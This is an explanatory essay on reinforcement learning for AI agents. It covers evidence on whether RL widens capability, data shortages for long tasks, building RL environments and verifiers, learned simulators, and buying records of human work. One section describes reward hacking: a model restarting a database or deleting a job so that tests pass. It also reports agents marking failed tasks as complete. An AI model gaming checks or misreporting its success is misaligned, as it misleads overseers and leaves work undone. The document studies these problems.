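Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 2% to 60% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Second problem, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model far more useful, but the trained model can solve fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate with 128 attempts per problem was about 9 percentage points higher before RL than after.

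Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the untrained model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that training a model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a better problem-solver, enabled it to solve problems that had been out of its reach, which RL hadn't done.

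The replies mostly accept the measurements but dispute what they mean. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and tracked its results on individual problems. During RL, the model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, its average success rate on two harder tests went from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

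Chen and colleagues blame the choice of training problems when training fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't widen the range and only makes the model's attempts less varied. When they trained a model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, it could solve more problems on difficult tests than the original model could. A model trained with DeepSeek's method learns nothing from such problems, but Chen and colleagues' method makes the failed attempts less likely, which pushes the model to try something else.

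Their final method concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model matched or beat the original on all four tests. The only large gain was on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

Even the same result can support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through RL on school mathematics. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before RL, but the share of problems it could not solve also fell by almost half. Their measurements inside the model showed no improvement in how well it recognised mistakes. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty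 in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features related to reasoning that seemed to be absent at the start of RL and present at the end.

The distinction may matter less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions just by getting better at steps it already knows. Because errors add up over a long task, a small gain in reliability per step can let a model finish tasks it almost never finished before.

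### How much exposure is enough

Nobody outside the companies knows what data the public models in these experiments were trained on, so it's hard to say what was new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic stories, which let them control exactly what each model had seen.

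In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL didn't expand the range of problems the model could solve at that length. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, also helped it with problems of 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved. This could explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested RL on subjects that pretraining had covered well, where RL had little to add.

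Another experiment comes close to testing whether skills spread to tasks with little data. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same arithmetic into two kinds of story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included many examples of one kind and only a few very simple examples of the other. RL then used both equally. The skill did not carry over to the rare kind when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. At 1%, the skill carried over even on the hardest problems.

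Whether that is encouraging depends on whether the 1% matters as a share of the training data or as an absolute amount. If the share matters, a rare job would need about 330 billion tokens in a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which no collection of work records is likely to reach. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is only 100 million, so if the absolute amount matters, a developer could buy enough data, about a thousand records of 100,000 tokens each. The experiment doesn't show which matters, because all the models trained on the same total amount.

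Models also seem to need a few examples of how to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills until they often scored above 69% on each. The models still usually failed when a problem required two of the skills together, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had the separate skills but had seen no combined examples didn't improve at all. This result conflicts with a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that RL alone could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

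Transfer in the other direction is easier. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, so developers should favour complete multi-step tasks that a program can check. For the outage, the model would practise on whole incidents instead of doing separate exercises in reading logs and restarting servers. Most of these results suggest that a model needs some exposure to a kind of work, though perhaps not very much, before RL can build on it.

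### The argument that long tasks would hold up progress

In 2025 a post on LessWrong argued that a lack of data about long tasks could delay advanced AI by anything from a few years to several decades. It was a response to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that expected a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman coder must be able to carry out projects that take a person about six months.
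2. It would have to keep track of at least a million tokens of code, results and messages, and models get worse as their input gets longer.
3. Models can learn to handle such long inputs only from long, relevant examples, meaning records of whole projects with their drafts, mistakes and feedback.
4. Hardly any such records are public, and models can't write good ones because they can't yet do the work.
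5. Developers must therefore collect the records by hand, which is slow.

The third step depends on an analogy: a model trained only on three-word phrases couldn't write a coherent paragraph, so a model trained on texts of a few thousand tokens shouldn't be able to handle a million-token text. But three-word phrases show very little grammar, while a two-hour task already involves planning, checking and changing one's mind. The disagreement is about how much a six-month project adds to that.

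The post also gives a mathematical reason why long inputs are hard. A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its input, so with N tokens each gets 1/N on average. This is true of the average, but a model can still give most of its attention to one token. To give a token half of the total when all the others score equally, the model must score it higher than the rest by:

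s = ln(N − 1)

The required difference is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million, so it only doubles when the input becomes a thousand times longer. Long inputs are a problem, but this calculation doesn't show that they are an insurmountable one.

The post measured progress by time horizons, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The first three figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last comes from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

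| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

At the old pace, a one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have grown to about three and a half hours by March 2026. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Neither caveat changes the upward trend. Even if the whole correction applied to the last figure, horizons grew at least 13-fold in those 13 months, a period when the post had expected missing data to become a serious obstacle.

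Models advanced from one-hour tasks to two-day tasks even though few public documents record two days of work from start to finish. This counts against the post's analogy. It is weaker evidence that models can do without such data, because developers were spending billions of dollars on new tasks and environments at the time and may have obtained the data faster than the post expected.

The claim about six-month projects is still open. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, more than 60 times the longest horizon METR can measure, which is 16 hours. That horizon is for 50% success, and a model that fails half the time is no substitute for an employee. According to the post, a one-hour horizon at 50% success shrank to 15 minutes at 80%. At the same ratio, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to four hours.

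METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with some general reasoning. Data for such work is plentiful, and the results are easy to check. The post points out that horizons apply to one field at a time, and that chess programs would have had enormous horizons long ago. The METR results therefore provide little evidence about accounting or nursing.

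### Fields with rich and thin data

If skill in software carried over completely, models should now be good at shorter tasks in other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) can test this on ordinary desktop programs. Its tasks average more than 250 steps, up from fewer than 30 in the first version, and most require information from at least two programs or services. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that there are 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

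A model with a 16-hour horizon that fails at a constant rate would finish a 1.6-hour task about 93% of the time (0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93). That is a rough standard for complete transfer. A much lower score on OSWorld 2.0 would mean that something is missing, but it wouldn't show what is missing.

Incident response already falls well short of this standard. The leading models failed most of the ITBench tasks, even though they could write and repair software that would take a person many hours. But incident response and office work both differ from software in other ways besides data. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

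| Kind of work | Public records of the process | Automatic scoring | Need to read a screen | Developers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | many | easy | small | very large |
| Responding to incidents | few | difficult | small | moderate |
| Office work in desktop programs | few | possible for some finished files | large | growing |

Software has the advantage in every column, so the pattern fits missing records and missing verifiers equally well.

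Some evidence supports each of the other explanations. Computer-use agents can identify the right button and still narrowly miss it, which is a failure of vision rather than of knowledge about the job. The official baseline results for OSWorld 2.0 mostly come from models that could only click and type on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets a model run text commands on the same machine to inspect files or process long documents. Any gain from these commands would require no new records of office work, though the system changes other things as well.

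Effort can also make a large difference. On AndroidWorld, a test of using phone apps, specialised agents have more or less mastered the simpler tasks that involve a single app, even though few people ever wrote down how they tap through a phone menu.

It is harder to judge whether skills spread to tasks that lack verifiers, because a test needs some way to score answers even in fields where training has none. *Agents' Last Exam* includes more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, and compares a model's finished work with a hidden reference, sometimes using another model as the judge. This works well for a report with a known right answer, but less well for advice whose value only becomes clear a year later. Bad scoring can also make a capable model look unskilled, or hide a lack of skill. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* tests, the same model did the work, played the user and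 helped with the scoring.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the two kinds of story varied only the amount of exposure, keeping the scoring, the effort and the form of the input the same. Exposure did matter, but the experiment used tiny models and artificial arithmetic.

A similar test of real work would start with one model and several jobs that have few public records. Researchers would train eight copies of the model for each job, one for each combination of three choices: with or without complete trajectories, with or without a reliable verifier, and with a screen or text commands. Every copy would get the same compute and staff time, and the tests would use companies and programs absent from the training data.

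| Main cause of the weakness | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| Missing records | adding trajectories, even without a verifier |
| Missing verifiers | adding a verifier, even without trajectories |
| Weak vision | replacing the screen with text commands |
| Too little effort | more staff time on any of the versions |

The jobs should include law, which has many records but no reliable verifier, and an opposite case, such as using obscure accounting software, which has few records but produces totals that a program can check. Models should do worse on the software if the main problem is missing records, and worse on law if it is missing verifiers.

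The researchers would also have to separate the trajectories from the verifier, which is difficult because the outcome in an incident record can serve as a verifier, so one group of models would need records with the outcomes removed. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, RL achieved nothing until the model had seen some demonstrations, which suggests that trajectories and verifiers might also depend on each other. If real jobs behave the same way, adding only records or only verifiers would do little.

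## Generating trajectories by machine

Developers can also have models produce trajectories. They put a model in an RL environment, let it attempt a task many times and save every step. This works well for software, because programs are easy to copy and tests can score the result. For most other work, the hard part is building a realistic environment and a verifier that can identify a good result.

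### What happens in an RL environment

To let a model practise on the checkout outage, a developer would need:

- a starting state, such as a working copy of the online shop in which a scheduled job is about to take every database connection
- a task, such as an instruction to get the checkout working again
- a set of allowed actions, such as reading logs, querying the database and running commands
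- a verifier, such as a program that makes ten test purchases a few minutes after the model has finished

The model issues a command, the copy of the shop carries it out, and the model reads the output before choosing its next command. When the model signals that the job is finished or runs out of steps, the verifier scores the attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then restores the starting state for the next attempt. Many attempts can also run side by side. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

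The saved commands and outputs, including any false starts, form a trajectory. Zheng found that human records show only the path an engineer took. Repeated attempts fill this gap. One can reverse the software update first and another can check the database first, so the developer sees where each choice leads.

The developer can then save only the attempts that passed and fine-tune a model to imitate them, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, or use RL on all the attempts. Saved successes are easy to reuse, for example to train a different model. With RL, the model also learns from failed attempts, but the environment must run throughout training. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes using the same tasks both ways.

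In the simplest version, the score applies to the whole attempt. If the model reverses the update for no good reason and then fixes the database, a passing score rewards both actions. Over many attempts, the pointless action should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so in RL the rewards and penalties for it can cancel out. A model trained only to imitate successful attempts learns the pointless action too.

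### When success is rare

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 of 16 attempts (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). When that happens, it has no successful attempt to imitate, and under DeepSeek's RL method it learns nothing from the failures.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 14 |
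| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 2% | 28% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

DeepSeek's formula gives a lot of weight to a single success among 15 failures, with an A of about 3.9 compared with about −0.3 for each failure. One lucky attempt can therefore start the model improving, after which successes become more common. A model that never succeeds doesn't get this start, although Chen and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it pushes the model away from failed attempts.

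The simplest remedy is to run more attempts, but this takes a lot of compute. At a 2% success rate, a model needs 50 attempts per success on average. If each attempt uses 100,000 tokens, one successful trajectory requires 5 million tokens. Kourabi and Patel add that running more attempts at once makes each one slower.

Developers can instead raise the success rate before RL starts by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from experts or a stronger model. They can also adjust the tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a program that rewrites a task to make it harder, easier or different, depending on how the model is doing. The program has to change the instruction, data, reference solution, tests and environment together, because a new instruction with old tests would produce wrong scores. The new version enters training only if it passes several checks, including one against the reference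 solution.

*Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis* borrows an idea from educational theory and aims for tasks that a model can't solve alone but can solve with guidance. An easier version of the outage task, for example, might include a hint to start with the database.

Developers can also turn parts of a failed attempt into correct examples of slightly different tasks. *Learn-by-interact* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to load a file from Google Drive into BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. At the fourth step it selected Google Cloud Storage instead of Drive, and the rest of the attempt went wrong. A language model then wrote new instructions that matched parts of what the first model had done. This lets developers use data they would otherwise throw away. But the new examples can't show the model how to select Drive, so they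 help least with the skill it lacked.

### Where the tasks come from

RL needs thousands of tasks, and writing them by hand is slow. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of a coding agent, calls building and validating tasks manually prohibitively expensive.

*What Makes Good Agentic Data?*, a 2026 survey, divides each example into an environment, a task, a trajectory and, usually, a verifier. Methods differ mainly in which part they make first. The survey proposes three standards, called ACE, for the resulting data. Accuracy means that the parts are consistent with one another and the steps work when a computer runs them. Complexity means difficulty for the model being trained. Diversity means a wide range of situations, which a developer can't get just by rewording the same task.

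Building forward starts with the environment. *AgentMercury* (2026) uses a program that turns a short description of a business into a working simulation, then writes many tasks for it, each with fixed scoring rules. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI research, the field where Forethought worries most about missing environments. A model picks a topic, proposes a problem and a data set, and writes the starting code and the scoring script. Another program then tests the task and repairs it if it doesn't run.

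Tasks written by a model can be impossible or reveal their own answers. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) therefore keeps a task only if every file it mentions exists and the agent can see the evidence it needs but not the expected outputs.

Developers can work backward from a result they know is reachable. In *State2State* (2026), a program explores an environment, records what it observes, and resets the environment. The model then has to reach one of the recorded observations by its own route. The program checks whether the model's result matches that observation, so nobody has to write an instruction or a test. *EnvLunch* (2026) uses a similar method and argues that even goals with no practical meaning can teach a model to act over many steps.

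A related method is to damage something that works. *DeepPrep* (2026) takes clean tables of data and adds errors by running known cleaning steps in reverse, so every error has a known repair. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a program that puts bugs into working software. It might remove a loop, undo an old fix or use a language model to write a subtle mistake, and it keeps each bug that makes at least one existing test fail. AIOpsLab likewise breaks working cloud systems. These tasks have solutions, but they cover only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include.

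Developers also turn existing software into training tasks. The SWE-rebench pipeline started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. It selected changes that came with tests and a good description of the problem, had a language model write installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after each change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and the tests that had already passed still did. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

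Vendors hire programmers to copy the interfaces of services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats so that AI models can practice using websites. Google has limited automated collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. It also owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it can train models on the originals.

Many office tasks need only tools that respond sensibly, and a small program can provide those. *Let It Flow* describes simulated services that store their current state as data and provide functions as tools. A simulated booking service could keep a list of free seats, and its booking function would remove a seat from the list so that it stays booked. Moonshot AI used simulated tools to train Kimi K2. Snowflake's *Agent World Model* describes generating environments automatically, including their databases, tools and verification, and running 1,024 copies at every training step.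 The company reports strong results on three benchmarks unlike the training tasks, though it hasn't shown how its models would perform inside a real business.

The amount of human writing about a program may still matter. *Learn-by-interact* compared tasks based on tutorials, documentation and similar material with tasks based only on the environment.

| Number of synthetic examples | Score with tasks based on the environment | Score with tasks based on human writing |
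|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 5,000 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| 10,000 | 39.6 | 48.0 |

The tasks based on human writing raised the score more than three times as much. If this is typical, machine-made practice will help less with a company's private software, which has no public tutorials.

### Practising on weaknesses

A model that has already mastered file handling gains little from another thousand file-handling tasks. Some developers therefore look at where a model fails and build new tasks around the failures. *AgentOmnia* (2026) presents a method that turns a diagnosis of the failures into a written specification of the skill to improve and the conditions that caused trouble. A program then generates varied tasks that preserve those conditions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rebuilding the tools, user behaviour and conditions present when a model failed, so that the model can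 practise in the same situation.

According to a summary of the paper, *CoEvolve* (2026) used a similar approach and improved scores by 19 to 23 percentage points on AppWorld and BFCL, two tests of tool use. The method looks for signs that the model has forgotten something, for tasks at the edge of its ability, and for rare situations.

Failed attempts can also go into the training data directly. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) describes training on selected decisions, on criticism of an attempt, or on a corrected continuation from the point where the attempt went wrong. The developer can leave the mistake in the text as context without training the model to produce it. A model could then learn from the engineer's wrong guess about the software update without learning to blame updates.

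All of this depends on a correct diagnosis, since extra practice in careful reasoning won't supply a missing fact.

### AOI and the cloud faults

Yang and colleagues tested how much a small model could gain from another model's attempts. AIOpsLab has 86 tasks on live cloud systems. Of these, 32 require the model to detect a fault, 28 to locate it, 13 to explain its cause, and 13 to repair it. Yang and colleagues' system, AOI, divides the work among four roles. The Observer decides what to do next, the Probe runs read-only commands, the Executor makes changes, and the Compressor shortens the output for the Observer.

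This division helped a lot before any training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 58.1% of the benchmark's tasks when it ran in AOI, compared with 14.7% in the benchmark's standard agent and 43.0% in STRATUS, an earlier multi-agent system. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, because it lets the model investigate without making the fault worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 49 of the 86 tasks in the standard agent. They chose 23 of these successful attempts and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as the Observer. At each step the Qwen3 model proposed four possible decisions, and another language model scored them on six criteria. The criteria with the most weight were the quality of the reasoning and whether the model was looking at the right part of the system. Scoring each step gave the Observer something to learn from even when it couldn't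 have finished the task.

The table shows the share of the other 63 tasks that each system solved.

| Kind of task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AOI before training | AOI after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault (22 tasks) | 54.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate it (22) | 40.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Explain its cause (12) | 8.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair it (7) | 57.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All tasks | 41.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% |

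The small model beat Sonnet by 27 tasks to 26, but the comparison favoured the small model. All the training tasks came from those that Sonnet had solved, so the test contained all of Sonnet's failures. On the full benchmark, Sonnet solved 57.0% of tasks in a single run, while the untrained Qwen3 model in AOI averaged 38.6%.

Comparing the Observer before and after training is fairer. Almost all of its improvement was in detecting faults, where a rough sign of trouble is often enough, and it got slightly worse at locating them. But 48 of the 63 test tasks involved kinds of fault absent from its training, so it learned something from 23 examples that carried over to new kinds of fault.

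The training used only successful trajectories, although the paper's title refers to turning failed ones into training signals. Yang and colleagues trained another model, the Evolver, on the 49 successes and had it rewrite each of the 37 failures as a corrected plan, with a successful attempt at a similar fault as a guide. They then put each plan in the Observer's prompt as advice. The next table covers only those 37 tasks. Each version tried every task five times, except the last, which tried each one four times.

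| Version of AOI | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Observer | 24.9% | 54% |
| Untrained Observer with repaired plans | 29.7% | 49% |
| Trained Observer | 33.5% | 49% |
| Trained Observer with repaired plans | 33.8% | 49% |

The repaired plans raised the untrained Observer's average by 4.8 points but the trained Observer's by only 0.3. They made the system succeed more consistently but didn't widen the range of tasks it could solve. None of the versions solved any of the three repair tasks. Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the plans, and the average rose from 7.18 for the original failures to 8.27 for the rewritten versions. The success rates are the better measure, though, because a plan can read better to another model without fixing the fault.

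### Learned simulators

A developer can't copy every computer system, because the software may be private or too complex for anyone to know all its connections. A learned simulator replaces the software with a model that predicts how the software would respond. Zheng's failed project tried to build one.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, trained video models to predict what appears on a computer's screen. Their long-term aim is a neural network that replaces the ordinary computer, but such a network could also serve as a place for agents to practise. It works in two steps:

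h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t)

x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x_t is the screen at moment t, u_t is the user's action or instruction, and h_t is the network's internal memory. F updates the memory, and G uses it to draw the next screen. An ordinary computer stores a new file on its disk, but in this design the file exists only as long as h retains its contents.

One model was trained on about 824,000 clips, totaling some 1,100 hours, of command-line sessions that people had shared publicly. The training took about 15,000 hours on H100 chips. Another model was trained on about 128,000 cleaner recordings of scripted sessions. The models drew readable text at ordinary sizes and reproduced effects such as scrolling and resizing a window.

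Their screens were much less reliable as records of a computation. On simple arithmetic, the simulated computer showed the right answer only 4% of the time. More explicit prompts raised this to 83%, but Zhuge and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is good at drawing what a prompt describes but doesn't really do the calculation. This would be a serious problem in a training environment. An agent that asked how many database connections were open would get a plausible number, and it might learn to diagnose faults from meaningless numbers.

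The tests were also easier than real practice would be. The clips lasted about five seconds, and the models followed instructions and actions from existing recordings. An agent in training would react to the simulator's own output, including its mistakes, and for much longer. The forty-minute checkout outage, for example, would run about 480 times as long as one clip.

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulator of a Linux desktop. The simulator learned from random clicks and the actions of AI agents, so it needed no recordings of people. It reliably predicted events such as a program opening. With synthetic examples, it also learned to simulate the game Doom, which wasn't installed on the recorded computer. Developers could use this flexibility to create new practice environments, but it also means that a convincing screen may not match any real program.

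Rivard and colleagues could make their recordings because they had a real desktop for the agents to use. Anyone who has a real desktop can also let agents practise on it, so a learned simulator would have to be cheaper, faster or safer to be worth building. A simulator would be most valuable for systems that nobody can copy, but recordings of those systems are usually missing too.

Developers can avoid invented responses by replaying an agent's old attempts. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes Google's Dream-RSI, which stores what an agent tried on a problem and what happened, then tests new search strategies against that record. Google said this needed up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than an existing system. But a replay can only show the results of steps taken in earlier attempts. Dream-RSI also doesn't train the underlying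 model; it only improves the search strategy.

### Passing the test without doing the job

If a verifier checks too little, it rewards attempts that don't solve the problem. In the outage environment, a model could restart the database just before the test purchases, which would free the connections for a few minutes. It could also delete the reporting job, but then the finance team would get no more reports. RL makes such shortcuts more common because it reinforces whatever scores well.

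As with checking synthetic text, even a small gap in the verifier matters a lot when real success is rare. Most of the trajectories that pass can then be shortcuts, and these receive the large value of A that a rare success gets.

DeepSeek checks new coding tasks for flaws before training on them. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, several agents attempt each task, and a separate agent reads their trajectories for factual errors, ways to cheat, and differences between the instruction and the scoring. This should find the obvious shortcuts, but a model that trains on the task for much longer may find others.

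An agent's own report of success cannot replace a verifier. *Meta-Task* (2026) reports that in 80.1% of failures on command-line tasks, the agent had marked the task as complete.

For work without a clear test, developers can use a rubric, a list of points that a good result should satisfy. *Agent-R²* (2026) extends this to office work. A program finds web pages that describe work with files, downloads related public files, and writes an instruction, a rubric and a reference result. The agent then attempts the task, working out the unrecorded steps by trial and error, and a model that can read images scores the finished document against the rubric and the reference.

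This could make far more kinds of work available for RL, but a rubric covers only what its author thought of. A financial report can contain every required section and still depend on a foolish assumption about next year's sales. The scoring model may also miss the mistake, especially if it learned accounting from the same textbooks as the agent. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still produced most rubrics.

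### Differences from real systems

Business software is hard to copy faithfully because one action can affect many systems. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes a database. A realistic environment needs all of these parts and has to reset them before every attempt. If it reset only the database, old jobs would still be waiting in the queue, and later attempts would start from a different state than the first.

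Ang and colleagues want computer systems to let agents create a separate copy of the system, try something there and roll it back. That would make practice on real software much safer. It wouldn't help with actions that have effects outside the system, such as filing a tax return or emailing a customer, so an environment has to simulate those.

Simulated companies also tend to be tidier than real ones. To counter this, the environments in *AgentOmnia* include distracting entries, unavailable resources and conflicting data. But deliberate faults can leave clues that real faults don't, such as the fault-injection software that misled some models in the ITBench tests. A model trained on such tasks for long enough might learn to look for that software first, which would raise its score but not help in a real outage.

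### What environments cost

A copy of a website's interface often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, compared with the roughly $7 billion a year that Depue estimates AI companies pay for data. A developer can reuse each copy to train later models. More than 35 companies sell environments, and Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from over a dozen partly to push prices down.

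A working copy of an accounting system, with realistic records and scoring that an accountant would trust, is probably much more expensive. Automatic task generation can spread that cost over many tasks if the scoring is automatic too. If an accountant paid $100 an hour spent an hour writing a reliable check for each of 10,000 tasks, the checks would cost $1 million. If the accountant instead spent an hour judging every attempt, one round of 16 attempts per task would cost $16 million, and the developer would pay again for every further round of training.

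## Recording people at work and buying company records

A developer can't build a realistic practice environment for accountancy without knowing what accountants do all day. Developers now pay for several kinds of record that can help: expert demonstrations, screen recordings, AI agent logs, and companies' old emails and files. Robots are a harder case because almost no suitable records exist, so someone has to create them.

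### Demonstrations by paid experts

The most direct method is to hire people who know a job and have them do it. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Project Mercury, a reported OpenAI project that employs more than 100 former investment bankers. Applicants talk to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, answer questions on financial statements and take a modelling test. Those who pass earn $150 an hour to write requests in simple terms and build the Excel models that answer them, such as a model of a company's restructuring.

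Each contractor submits about one spreadsheet model a week. A reviewer comments on it, and the contractor fixes problems before the work enters OpenAI's systems. If a model takes ten hours, it costs $1,500. At that price, 100 contractors would produce 5,200 models a year for about $7.8 million. That is very little data for pretraining, but fine-tuning needs far fewer examples, and a good spreadsheet can also serve as the reference answer for an RL task.

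If OpenAI keeps the first version and the reviewer's comments, it also gets a partial record of how experts find and repair mistakes. That record still leaves out an assumption a banker tried for an hour and dropped before submitting. The tasks are exercises, so no client changes the terms halfway through and no colleague has the only correct sales figures.

### Recording screens

Software that records the screen, mouse and keyboard captures the intermediate steps of a task. The open-source project OpenCUA used this method to build AgentNet, a 2025 data set of about 22,600 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. The recordings didn't include people's reasons for their actions or mark their mistakes, so a language model later wrote reasoning for each step and compared the screen before and after each action to flag mistakes. The reliability of those flags depends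 on the model.

An employer can record far more computer work than a research project can. Ten thousand employees who each spend 1,800 hours a year at a computer would produce 18 million hours of recordings. Meta tried recording its own staff in 2026. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a blog post that collects press reports, describes mandatory software that captured keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against it, and Meta responded by adding a button that paused the recording for 30 minutes and exempting a small group of employees.

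Meta suspended the programme in June, after the collected data turned out to be visible across the company. The data reportedly included private conversations and performance records (IBTimes UK, *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*). Better access controls might have prevented the leak, but a programme that records everything someone does at work will always collect much that has nothing to do with the job.

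### Learning from video without labels

A great deal of video already shows people using software, but most of it shows only the screen. A model that watches a spreadsheet tutorial can see a column of totals appear without knowing which keys produced it, so it has no action to imitate. Developers can fill in the actions as follows:

1. People do tasks while a program records both the screen and every key press and mouse movement.
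2. A labelling model trains on these recordings to identify the action that someone took between one frame and the next.
3. The labelling model goes through a much larger collection of ordinary video and adds the likely actions.
4. A second model trains on the result and learns to choose the next action itself.

The labelling model estimates P(a_t | x_t, x_{t+1}), where x_t is the screen at moment t and a_t is the action. The second model estimates P(a_t | x_1, …, x_t), which is harder because its input doesn't include the next screen. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the user almost certainly clicked on it. Predicting the click from only the frames before the menu opens requires inferring what the user wants.

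OpenAI demonstrated the method in 2022 with the video game Minecraft. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their actions. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and then labelled about 70,000 hours of internet video. A second model, trained on the labelled video and then with some reinforcement learning, could make diamond tools in the game, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes.

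Office work is harder to label than Minecraft, where most actions immediately change the picture. Copying a spreadsheet cell may change almost nothing on the screen, and the number someone types may have come from a phone call. If the labelling model gets 95% of actions right, a recording with 300 actions has 15 wrong labels. Random errors partly cancel out over many recordings, but if the labelling model always misses the copy command, a model trained on its labels learns to paste without copying first. The video also can't show what the engineer in the checkout outage was thinking while she watched the graphs.

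### Logs from agents already at work

When an AI agent works for a customer, the program that runs it can save every command and result as a trajectory, so no one has to film the work or guess the steps. The log also includes the points where the user corrected the agent. Depue expects such data from consumer products to become very valuable to developers.

Some companies are paid to provide such data. Micro1, a start-up that sells training data, gives companies agents that are still in development and collects feedback on the agents' work, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Business Insider report. Palazzolo reports in *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* that Micro1 also offered to pay the head of a Michigan heating and air-conditioning company to learn to use AI in his business.

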